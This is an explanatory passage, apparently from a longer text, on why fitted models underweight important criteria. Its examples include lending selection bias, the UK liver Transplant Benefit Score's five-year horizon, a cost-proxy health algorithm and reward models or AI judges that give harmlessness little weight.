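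More recently, in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2025), Nikita Kozodoi and colleagues studied an online lender that had approved a random sample of about 2,000 applicants without scoring them. Roughly two-thirds of that sample defaulted, compared with about two-fifths of the borrowers the lender had selected. They used the random sample to test a method that adds only some of the refused applicants to the training data, with estimated labels. Models trained this way predicted repayment better than models trained with earlier corrections.

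These tests measured the accuracy of whole models. A small loss of accuracy does not show that every weight is right, because a model can score one uncommon kind of applicant wrongly and still rank most people well. In the example, only applicants with a past bankruptcy would get the wrong score.

Loan officers know what they looked for in an interview, which the database doesn't record. But they don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid either. An officer who has turned away nearly every bankrupt applicant for 20 years has had little chance to learn whether the policy was too strict. A lender can find out how often such applicants default by approving a random sample of those it would otherwise refuse. If 25 of 100 such loans defaulted, the 95% interval for the default rate would run from about 17% to 34%, far above the 5% that the model predicts. The test would cost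 the lender the losses from perhaps 20 more defaults than it would have among 100 ordinary borrowers.

### A narrow range of values

Selection can also hide a criterion's effect by leaving too little variation in the criterion. Patients with liver cancer, for example, usually join a transplant waiting list only if their tumours are small, so data from the list contain little information about the effect of large tumours.

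If r is the correlation between a criterion and the outcome among all cases, and u is the criterion's standard deviation in the selected group divided by its standard deviation among all cases, the correlation in the selected group is

r' = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The formula follows from splitting the outcome's variance in two. When both variables are standardised, the criterion explains r² of the variance and other causes explain 1 − r². Selecting cases by the criterion shrinks the explained part to u²r² and leaves the rest alone. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3,

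r' = 0.15 / √(0.75 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.17

The criterion explains 25% of the variance among all cases but only 3% in the selected group.

The raw coefficient does not change, because one more unit of the criterion still has the same effect on the outcome, but it becomes harder to estimate. Its standard error is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as large for the same number of cases, and a developer would need about 11 times as many cases to restore the precision. The lasso makes the problem worse because it can remove a small weight entirely. With a single standardised criterion and the penalty from the earlier lasso example, with 0.2 in place of 0.1, the lasso would reduce a weight of 0.5 to 0.3 and a weight of 0.17 to zero.

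During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let 1,036 men begin pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. Robert Thorndike reported the results in *Personnel Selection* (1949). Across the whole group, a test of physical coordination correlated 0.40 with success in training. Among the 136 men who would normally have qualified, the correlation was −0.03.

The narrower range was probably only one cause. The Air Forces normally selected men by a composite of several tests, so a man with poor coordination could qualify only by doing very well on the others. The men who qualified despite poor coordination therefore tended to have other strengths. Dawes made the same point about graduate admissions in 1975. A department that accepts students with low test scores only when their other qualities are outstanding may find that test scores do not predict success among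 its students.

Instructors who had trained unselected recruits would have seen badly coordinated men fail, and the records of qualified pilots would not include those failures. But the instructors would be wrong to insist that coordination is a good way to choose among men who have already qualified. Coordination does not matter much within that group, so a model that will score only qualified men loses little by ignoring it.

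Overseers can also be wrong about cases outside the observed range. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is constant, and that selection depended only on the criterion itself. If the effect levels off outside the observed range, correcting 0.17 to 0.5 exaggerates it. Chance adds further uncertainty. With 200 selected cases, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.17 runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, which corresponds to about 0.11 to 0.73 for all cases.

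### Noisy measurements

A criterion can be very important even when the score used to measure it is mostly error. This may be true of an automated safety rating of a chatbot's answers or a nurse's hurried estimate of a patient's pain.

Suppose two criteria each have a variance of 1 and correlate 0.8, and each should get a weight of 0.5. The developer measures the first perfectly but the second with random error, which also has a variance of 1. The fitted weights will be about 0.79 and 0.13.

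Because the first criterion is already in the model, the second can earn weight only through the part of it that the first does not predict. That part has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the error adds 1. The true weight shrinks in proportion:

b₂ = 0.5 × 0.36 / (0.36 + 1) ≈ 0.13

The first criterion takes over much of what the second has lost:

b₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.36/1.36) ≈ 0.79

If the two criteria were uncorrelated, the second would keep a weight of 0.25, so the correlation makes the noise much more damaging. An overseer who compared the two fitted weights would conclude that the first criterion matters six times as much as the second. With more cases, the developer would only estimate the same wrong weights more precisely. Measuring the second criterion more accurately would help. If the developer measured it four times in each case and used the average, its weight would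 rise to 0.30 and the first criterion's would fall to 0.66.

Records can also lose information systematically. The pneumonia database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, so Cooper and colleagues could not tell them apart. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. A doctor may be right to worry more about a pulse of 115 than one of 65, but a model fitted to those records could not learn the difference.

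Doctors and other overseers often observe the quality more directly than the database records it. They may be right about the quality but still wrong to demand a larger weight for its noisy score. In the example, weights of 0.79 and 0.13 best predict the outcome from the available measurements, adding about 0.07 to the unavoidable average squared error. Restoring both weights to 0.5 would raise the added error to 0.25, because the model would pass on more of the measurement error.

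Noise is a weak explanation for a low weight unless someone has measured it. If two independent measurements of the second criterion correlate at about 0.5, the error is as large as in the example. If they correlate at 0.95, random error is too small to explain why a criterion that should have received a weight of 0.5 received 0.13.

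## Models trained to predict the wrong outcome

A model trained to predict the wrong outcome cannot give a criterion its proper weight, even with complete and accurate records. If developers choose a target that leaves out what the criterion affects, they remove its influence before fitting starts, although it remains an input.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018, the UK offered donor livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the whole country. For most adults, the order of offers depends on a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated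 livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

When a liver becomes available, the formula compares two forecasts for each compatible patient:

benefit = predicted days alive in the next five years with this liver − predicted days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The patient with the largest benefit gets the first offer. Five years is 1,826 days, so neither forecast can exceed that number.

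NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* methods paper, from 2021, describes how statisticians built the forecasts. They fitted the original waiting-list model to patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the original post-transplant model to patients who received livers in the same years. Both are Cox models, in which the probability of being alive at time t is

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)

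S₀(t) is the survival curve of a reference patient, the x's measure how a patient differs from that reference, and the b's are the weights. The predicted days alive are the area under S(t) from today to the end of year five, so survival after that isn't counted.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. They distinguish the construct, which is what the developers wanted to predict, from the target, which is what the model predicts. Here the construct is the extra life a transplant gives, and the target is the part of it that falls within five years.

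### How the five-year cap works against the young

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. A transplant would give the younger patient 32 more years and the older one 14. But within the first five years, the younger patient gains only 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older one gains 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient gets the liver. The 30-year-old would get priority only if the forecasts covered more than 17 years.

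In a modelling study published in 2024, Edinburgh researchers tested whether the real score behaves this way. They calculated its forecasts using the ages and blood results of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit between 2002 and 2023, along with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list.

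| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| Benefit in days | 1,317 | 706 | 611 |

The benefits differ slightly from the results of subtracting the rows, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Older patients had nearly twice the predicted benefit of younger patients, and almost all of the gap came from survival without a transplant. The two groups were about equally ill by UKELD, the UK's blood-test score for liver disease severity, with a median of 56 in each.

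Most recipients live for at least five years after a transplant, so their forecasts bunch together just below the cap. For the middle half of the older patients, predicted survival with a transplant ran from 1,563 to 1,628 days, a range of about two months. Without a transplant, it ran from 144 to 473 days. The formula gives a day the same weight in both forecasts, but the post-transplant forecast matters little because it hardly varies between patients.

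This defeats much of the purpose of the score. The UK already had a way to rank patients by need, and the main argument for the new formula was that it would also account for how long people live after surgery. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the formula mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant.

Age therefore has a strong influence, but in the opposite direction to the one many people would expect from a score that aims to gain years of life. The score leaves out survival beyond year five, when young recipients have the most to gain. The Edinburgh researchers found that some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

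These figures are the formula's predictions, not records of who received livers, and the predictions for younger patients are uncertain. A median of 861 days is more than two years, but most people on the waiting list have received a transplant, died or left the list within two years, so the statisticians had little evidence about anyone who waited longer. The estimate of younger patients' survival without a transplant could be too high or too low, but the target would ignore what happens after year five either way.

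### Which outcome the overseers wanted

Whether five years is the wrong target depends on what the scheme is for. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest people first, ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after surgery, and ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most extra life from a transplant. The same liver would often go to a different patient depending on which ranking was used.

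A five-year limit does little harm if an overseer mainly wants to prevent deaths on the list, because a 65-year-old who would die within months then has a stronger claim than a 30-year-old who can probably wait. But the limit leaves out much of what matters to an overseer who wants the most years of life from each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant states both aims, and the limit favours preventing deaths on the list.

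A longer horizon would help young patients less than one might expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (Alim, Lawendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the years of life that US patients with transplants and similar patients without them had over 16 years.

| Age | Years lived with a transplant | Years lived without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
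| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

The oldest group now gains the least, but the youngest doesn't gain the most, because young patients without transplants survived relatively long. The 16-year cap still cuts off more of a 25-year-old's life than of a 70-year-old's. The gains are also uncertain because Alim and colleagues left out patients who died within a year of surgery, and only about 10% of the patients without transplants had five or more years of follow-up. The results support the complaint that the horizon matters, but they don't show that the youngest patients should always come first.

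Predicting survival over a longer period would still leave some criteria out of the score. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient describes itching so severe that sleep and work became almost impossible. Such a symptom can ruin someone's life without shortening it, so giving it weight would not help a model predict survival. The organisations want quality of life to help decide who gets a liver, and the draft of an official review recommended including it in a new score based on need, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025.

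The British Liver Trust says the liver allocation scheme ignores waiting time for most patients because research shows that it doesn't help with need, utility or benefit. That research does not address the argument people made about kidneys, that it is fair to give priority to those who have waited longer.

### Why cancer appeared to prolong life

Liver cancer also lost influence in the score, but for a different reason. Several of the Edinburgh researchers had reported the problem a year earlier in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). They added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This should have lowered predicted survival without a transplant, but it typically raised it to about 2.1 times its previous value with a small tumour and about 1.5 times with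 a large one.

The error made cancer patients seem less in need of a liver. Attia and colleagues found that these patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, excluding the period when it was suspended during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cancer patients were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they died or became too ill (95% interval 22% to 106%).

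NHS Blood and Transplant fits separate models to patients with and without cancer, so adding cancer to a record moves the patient to a different formula with its own reference curve. There was no weight for cancer, so nobody could have found the mistake by looking it up.

The methods paper contains a likely explanation. The models included the year in which a patient joined the list, so the statisticians had to choose which year's risk to apply to new patients. They used the first year in each dataset, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. In the non-cancer model, 2006 had the highest risk of death of any year. In the cancer model, the risk in 2009 was about half that in 2010 and 40% of that in 2011. New patients without cancer therefore got the risk from an unusually bad year, while new cancer patients got the risk from a fairly good one.

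NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* results paper shows the effect of this choice in a simulated year of offers, with about 556 livers and 1,194 patients, 21% of whom had cancer. Under the original model, a cancer patient ranked first for 26 of the livers. Changing only the reference year for cancer, from 2009 to 2011, raised that number to 104.

For the new version, the statisticians added patients up to 2016 and replaced the unreliable waiting-list curves with curves based on published survival data. Cancer patients then ranked first for 82 livers, or 15%. NHS Blood and Transplant switched to the new estimates in October 2022. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked as intended.

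Even with the sign of the cancer effect corrected, an accurate five-year score could give cancer patients fewer livers than their share of the list. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues, 2023) covers US patients listed between 2010 and 2019. At the same level of liver function, patients with cancer survived for less time without a transplant, the opposite of the UK prediction. But their livers usually worked better. Over five years, the average recipient without cancer gained 2.30 years of life, compared with 1.19 for recipients whose tumours met the standard size limits. The UK working group rejected versions of the score that ranked cancer patients first much less often, or more often, than their share of the list, so it was partly applying a standard of fairness that is not part of the outcome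 the score predicts.

### The case for the score

Four transplant specialists from Leeds and London answered the cancer criticism a few months later with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

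In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared registry data from before and after the scheme began. They found that mortality on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001) and survival from the date of joining the list rose (p = 0.005). Survival after transplant did not get worse. The Edinburgh researchers also acknowledge that the scheme reduced short-term deaths on the list and evened out mortality across age groups.

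The formula's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The UK switched from regional to national offering at the same time, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this change alone may have helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. The longer-term results are also mixed. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10–11% before it. The period after the change includes the pandemic, which disrupted transplants.

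Some critics have overstated the age effect. Narayanan and colleagues quote a liver specialist who told the *Financial Times* that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that, over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them highest for expected benefit. Another 285 people of that age had received livers by other routes.

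The ninety-month review counts 2,389 livers that went to named patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, which averages somewhat under 1,000 every three years. Those 133 people aged 17 to 39 therefore received roughly one in seven of these livers, while their age group made up about one in six of the patients in the 2021 simulation. The periods don't match exactly, so this comparison is rough. It suggests that the score did not exclude young adults, but it can't show whether they received as many livers as they would have under a longer horizon.

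### When cost stands in for illness

The liver score predicts survival, which is the right kind of outcome, but over too short a period. Developers can also train a model to predict the wrong kind of outcome. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

US hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. The overseers wanted to identify the people with the greatest health needs, but the developers trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care. They chose cost because insurance claims record it in detail and sick people usually cost more to treat.

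Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with their medical records. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those referred, but would have made up 46.5% if equally ill patients had had equal chances of referral.

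The bias came from the model's target, which was cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have reproduced that gap. Race was not an input to the model, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

The same mechanism can produce a near-zero weight. Suppose many patients have untreated depression and rarely see a doctor about it. Their depression adds little to next year's bills, so a model trained to predict cost gives it little weight. A doctor who objects that depression is a serious illness is right about the patients' need for care, even though the low weight is accurate for predicting cost.

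### Why better data on the same target do not help

With most faults in a dataset, developers can make progress by collecting more cases or measuring the criteria better. A target error survives both. A simple property of linear regression explains why. Suppose the outcome that overseers care about is the sum of a part that the target counts and a part that it omits. If an analyst fits each of them to the same criteria by least squares, the weights add up in the same way:

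weight for the full outcome = weight for the counted part + weight for the omitted part

In the example of the two liver patients, the younger patient gains 2 years within the five-year limit and the older one gains 4, a difference of −2. After year five, the younger patient gains 30 more years and the older one gains 10, a difference of +20, so the full difference is +18. More data on the first five years would make the estimate of −2 more precise but would not help estimate the +20. Removing age from the inputs, as some people propose, would stop the formula from penalising youth directly, but the later years would still not count.

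Obermeyer and colleagues used the same patients and the same inputs to train two models, one to predict costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

NHS Blood and Transplant's 2022 update used newer data but kept the five-year target. It moved cancer patients up the ranking because a poor choice of reference curve, not the target, had held them down. It did not give young patients a similar boost. In the simulation of the new model, patients aged 17 to 49 received 131 livers, compared with 156 in that year's actual transplants. Some of that drop came from the higher priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older, and the actual transplants did not always follow the score.

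By then, data availability was a weaker reason for the cap. The statisticians drew the updated transplant records from the registry in April 2021, and the records covered operations from 2006 onward. Some recipients could therefore have had 15 years of follow-up, but the model used only the first five.

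## Reward models that ignore safety and other stated criteria

The liver score and the cost model both predicted measurable outcomes. A reward model usually predicts which answer a rater prefers, so its weights depend on who the raters were, which answers they saw and how well an automated judge scored each criterion. Any of these can leave a safety criterion with almost no weight.

### Ten judges and 14 simulated people

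Sprejer and colleagues took their 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers. For each answer, they chose one of their 14 characters at random and had Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, score it in the role of that character. They then compared several ways of predicting the score from the ten judges' marks.

| Method | R² (share of variation explained) |
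|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of the ten marks | 0.498 |
| Simple scores rescaled by linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The regression in the third row adjusted the scale of the simple scores, so correcting the scale probably accounts for more than half of the additive model's advantage over the plain average. Fitting a separate curve for each criterion added only about three percentage points.

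Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by how much the additive model used them. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, followed closely by creativity and helpfulness. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth contributed least, and the ranking was stable over 20 training runs. The researchers call the low rank of harmlessness concerning for safety-critical uses. They also suggest that developers might remove low-ranked judges as redundant, which would be a mistake if the concern about harmlessness is justified.

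José Faustino, a member of the team, describes an earlier version that grew out of a 48-hour hackathon. It used 10,000 answers and eight characters, and its additive model had an R² of 0.56. The curves for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style rose steadily, while those for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or wavy. The later version found a similar result in a sample five times as large, so the finding is less likely to be due to chance. But both versions used UltraFeedback and simulated scores, so a fault in either would affect both.

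### Rival explanations for the harmlessness result

The sample may contain too few harmful answers. UltraFeedback's own ratings cover truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following but not harm, which suggests that its makers had other qualities in mind. The model's errors in Faustino's version had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If 4 of the 1,600 answers used for fitting were seriously harmful and the characters marked each down by one point out of ten, the standard error of that penalty would be about 1.8/√4 = 0.9 points, and the penalty would be hard to tell from zero. We would also expect wavy curves if a handful of answers determined their shape at low marks.

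The harmlessness marks may also reflect things other than danger, such as the style of a refusal. In the judge's scoring guide, a mark between 2.0 and 2.9 covers excessive apologies and awkward refusals as well as vague safety advice. If most answers were safe, much of the variation in the marks could come from how the refusals were written.

Simulated labels are a weakness of the whole experiment. When the researchers replaced the score from a single random character with the average score from all 14, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695, so disagreement among the characters had obscured part of the pattern. For models fitted to one character at a time, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Sprejer and colleagues did not calibrate the simulated scores against human ratings, and they acknowledge that it is circular to use language models both to score the criteria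 and to supply the target.

Overlap between the judges could also explain the result. The truthfulness guide reserves its lowest marks for answers that include unsafe medical or legal misinformation, and the harmlessness guide does the same for dangerous medical or legal advice. An answer that recommends a fatal dose of a drug would lose marks on both. The low rank of honesty fits this explanation, since the honesty and truthfulness guides both cover how well an answer expresses uncertainty. But the overlap is incomplete, since an accurate recipe for a poison would score well on truthfulness and badly on harmlessness.

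The researchers computed importance as 1 minus the p-value of each judge's curve, and a p-value depends on more than effect size. The table gives approximate values for a linear model that was fitted to 1,600 answers and had an R² of 0.575.

| Standardised weight | Importance if the judges do not overlap | Importance if other judges predict 80% of the criterion's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
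| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A weight of 0.05 looks as important as one ten times as large when there is no overlap, but clearly less important when there is, even though its effect on the score is the same. A criterion with no effect would average 0.5, not zero.

The 20 runs do not settle the matter, because they all used the same answers and varied the strength of the smoothing penalty and the number of pieces in each curve. The experiment supports the claim that harmlessness had no clearly detectable separate effect on these scores, but it does not show that the characters were indifferent to harm, let alone that users are.

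### Poor raters and unimportant rules

Sprejer and colleagues' sample may have contained little harm to detect. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data that other researchers had collected specifically to study safety, and still found that some safety rules hardly helped predict people's choices.

The researchers combined two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into about 70,000 pairs of answers in which a person had marked the better one. With help from GPT-4, they selected ten safety rules from a pool of 100, including one against stereotyping by race, gender or sexual orientation. The language model Llama 3 70B then rated every answer on every rule.

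For each rule they calculated two numbers. Accuracy is how often the rule's rating was higher for the answer that people preferred. Entropy measures how widely the ratings are spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of answers that received each possible rating. H is 0 if every answer gets the same rating, and log 5, or about 1.6, if the ratings are spread evenly over five levels.

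Rules with higher entropy had lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.84 in HH-RLHF, −0.96 in PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 in the combined data. Each correlation is based on only ten rules, but the pattern also appeared when a smaller model rated 170,000 pairs.

Li and colleagues also prove that a rule whose ratings do not separate better answers from worse ones will get a negligible weight. For each pair, let d be the rule's rating of the preferred answer minus its rating of the rejected one, and let P be the probability that the current model gives to the human choice. Each step of training under the Bradley–Terry formula changes the rule's weight in proportion to the sum of

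d × (1 − P)

over all pairs. If every weight starts at zero, P is 0.5 for every pair, and the first step is proportional to the sum of the d's. For a rule that rates preferred answers no higher on average, that sum is about zero and the weight stays where it was. In later steps, pairs that the model still gets wrong count for more. The weight remains small only if the rule's ratings are also unrelated to those errors, a condition that can fail when two weak criteria are useful in combination.

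Ratings can have maximal entropy and still separate good answers from bad, although the theorem equates maximal entropy with a failure to do so. Suppose a judge spreads its ratings evenly from 1 to 5 and always gives the safer answer the higher rating. Its entropy is as high as possible, yet it never makes a mistake about safety. The correlation was found for these rules and raters, and it might not hold for others.

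Li and colleagues set each rule's weight directly from its entropy, H, making the weight proportional to e^(−H/2). On the safety tests of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, this was 88.5% accurate, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. The method has an advantage for rare but serious violations. A rule that 1 answer in 1,000 breaks has an entropy of only 0.008, so its weight is close to the largest possible, whereas a fitting procedure might give it almost none.

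A negligible fitted weight can come from a bad judge of the rule. Suppose people choose the answer that better protects privacy in 90% of pairs, and a judge gives +1 to the answer it considers more private and 0 to the other. If the judge is always right about privacy, its rating agrees with people's choices in 90% of pairs, and the Bradley–Terry weight is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If it gets 40% of the privacy comparisons wrong, the agreement falls to

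0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

and the weight falls to 0.32. If it guesses, the weight is zero. People care equally about privacy in all three cases.

Other research makes poor ratings a plausible explanation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models agreed fairly well on visible features, such as whether an answer to a request about violence was a refusal, but were less suited to judgements that depend on context. Individual judges were reasonably consistent but often disagreed with each other, so repeating one judge's ratings would not expose the problem. Raw agreement can also be misleading when nearly all answers are safe. Two judges who each flag a random 5% of answers will agree on about 90.5% of them.

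Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their prior. A company that writes or rewrites its own definition of harm may therefore still get scores based on a different one.

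Li and colleagues' data cannot show how much of each rule's low accuracy comes from the rater and how much has other causes. A rule against sexual content, for example, is little help in choosing between two answers about tax, however well the rater applies it. The people who labelled the pairs may also not have cared about some of the rules.

### Official weights against learned weights

Overseers can assign the weights themselves instead of fitting them. A comparison by Fan and colleagues seems at first to be evidence against this. They used PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each answer actually satisfies and includes official importance weights. Two language models served as judges, and the researchers combined each judge's scores in five ways, for ten settings in total. They measured the share of answer groups that each method ranked entirely correctly.

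Compared with equal weights, the official weights lowered accuracy in four settings, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. Weights learned from labelled data raised accuracy in nine of the ten settings and lowered it by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth.

The losses from official weights were small, at most 0.96 percentage points. The results vary in steps of about 0.19 points, which implies that the test had roughly 520 groups. The largest loss is therefore about five groups, and the largest gain, 1.73 points, is about nine.

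The test treats the answer that satisfies more criteria as the better one, regardless of their weights. Suppose one answer to a medical question satisfies only an essential criterion with a weight of 5, and another satisfies two optional criteria with a weight of 1 each. The official weights favor the first answer by 5 to 2, but the test counts that as an error. Even with a perfect judge, the official weights could therefore reduce accuracy because they favor essential criteria, as their designers intended.

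The comparison is better evidence about judges than about how important the criteria are. With a perfect judge, equal weights would reproduce this ranking every time. With a real judge, learned weights can do better because they compensate when the judge's scores separate good from bad answers more widely on some criteria than on others. A criterion might get a low learned weight because the judge already exaggerates the differences between answers on it.

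Correcting the judge's margins directly can make its rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average margin. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of correctly ranked groups fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small margin also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores.

### Preference data that penalise refusals

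If labelers prefer harmful answers, better judges will not raise the weight of harmlessness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in seven public datasets without choosing the criteria in advance.

Their method turns both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then breaks the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

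| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. Of the features Movva and colleagues measured, refusal had the largest effect on votes. They checked examples with high values of this feature and found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer that most voters chose. Some refusals are needless, and users would be right to vote against those.

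Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it did worse than a model that ignored harmlessness would. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other tests, which included mathematics and instruction following.

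The votes may accurately record what the voters wanted for themselves. Someone who asks for instructions to hurt another person will prefer the answer that provides them, but the potential victim has no vote. In that case, the low weight on refusals comes from a target that leaves out some of the people affected. Labels based on a written policy, as in the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, would avoid that omission.

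Mixing datasets can turn two strong, opposing preferences into a weight of zero. The people who labelled HH-RLHF preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas LMArena's voters preferred compliance. If refusals had a weight of 0.6 in one dataset and −0.6 in another of the same size and kind, a single weight fitted to both would be zero. Developers often combine datasets, and the conflict would not be visible in the overall weight.

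The sustainability result probably doesn't reflect hostility to environmentalism, since three-quarters of the people who labelled that dataset placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A traveller who asks for a cheap hotel may not want a paragraph about carbon emissions. But a reward model could also apply the penalty to questions where the environment does matter.

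Before anyone collects labels, the same method can show which preferences a dataset can measure, for example whether enough pairs compare a refusal with an answer that complies. Checking for gaps at this stage would take much less work than discovering them later from a near-zero weight.

### The implicit weights of AI judges

Many developers ask one language model which answer is better overall, instead of scoring each criterion separately. This method doesn't produce explicit weights, but researchers can estimate them from the model's choices, much as psychologists did with stockbrokers.

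*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 language models as judges, using about 50,000 pairs of answers. Each model chose an overall winner and compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmfulness. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict each model's overall choices from the attribute comparisons.

The judges mostly agreed on how the responses differed but weighted those differences differently. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons in which both gave a clear answer. The judges' fitted weights, however, had an average correlation of only 0.61. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because weights fitted to separate halves of one judge's data were very similar, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and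 Gemma 4 31B gave more to following instructions than to correctness.

When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. In clear cases, then, failure to perceive the attribute seems a weaker explanation for a low weight on harmfulness than for a low weight on accuracy. But judges who agree can share a mistaken idea of harm.

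Naming a criterion such as harmlessness in a judge's instructions gives overseers limited control over how much weight it gets. Cao and colleagues told each judge to consider the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, agreement with those labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the judge's implicit weights moved slightly further from the target weights. Fitting new weights to the same six attribute judgements raised agreement to 68.6%.

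A judge may also change its weights from one reading to the next. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They reworded and reordered each plan in 55 ways without changing its substance, and asked Gemini 3 Flash how satisfied each traveller would be and how much weight each deserved.

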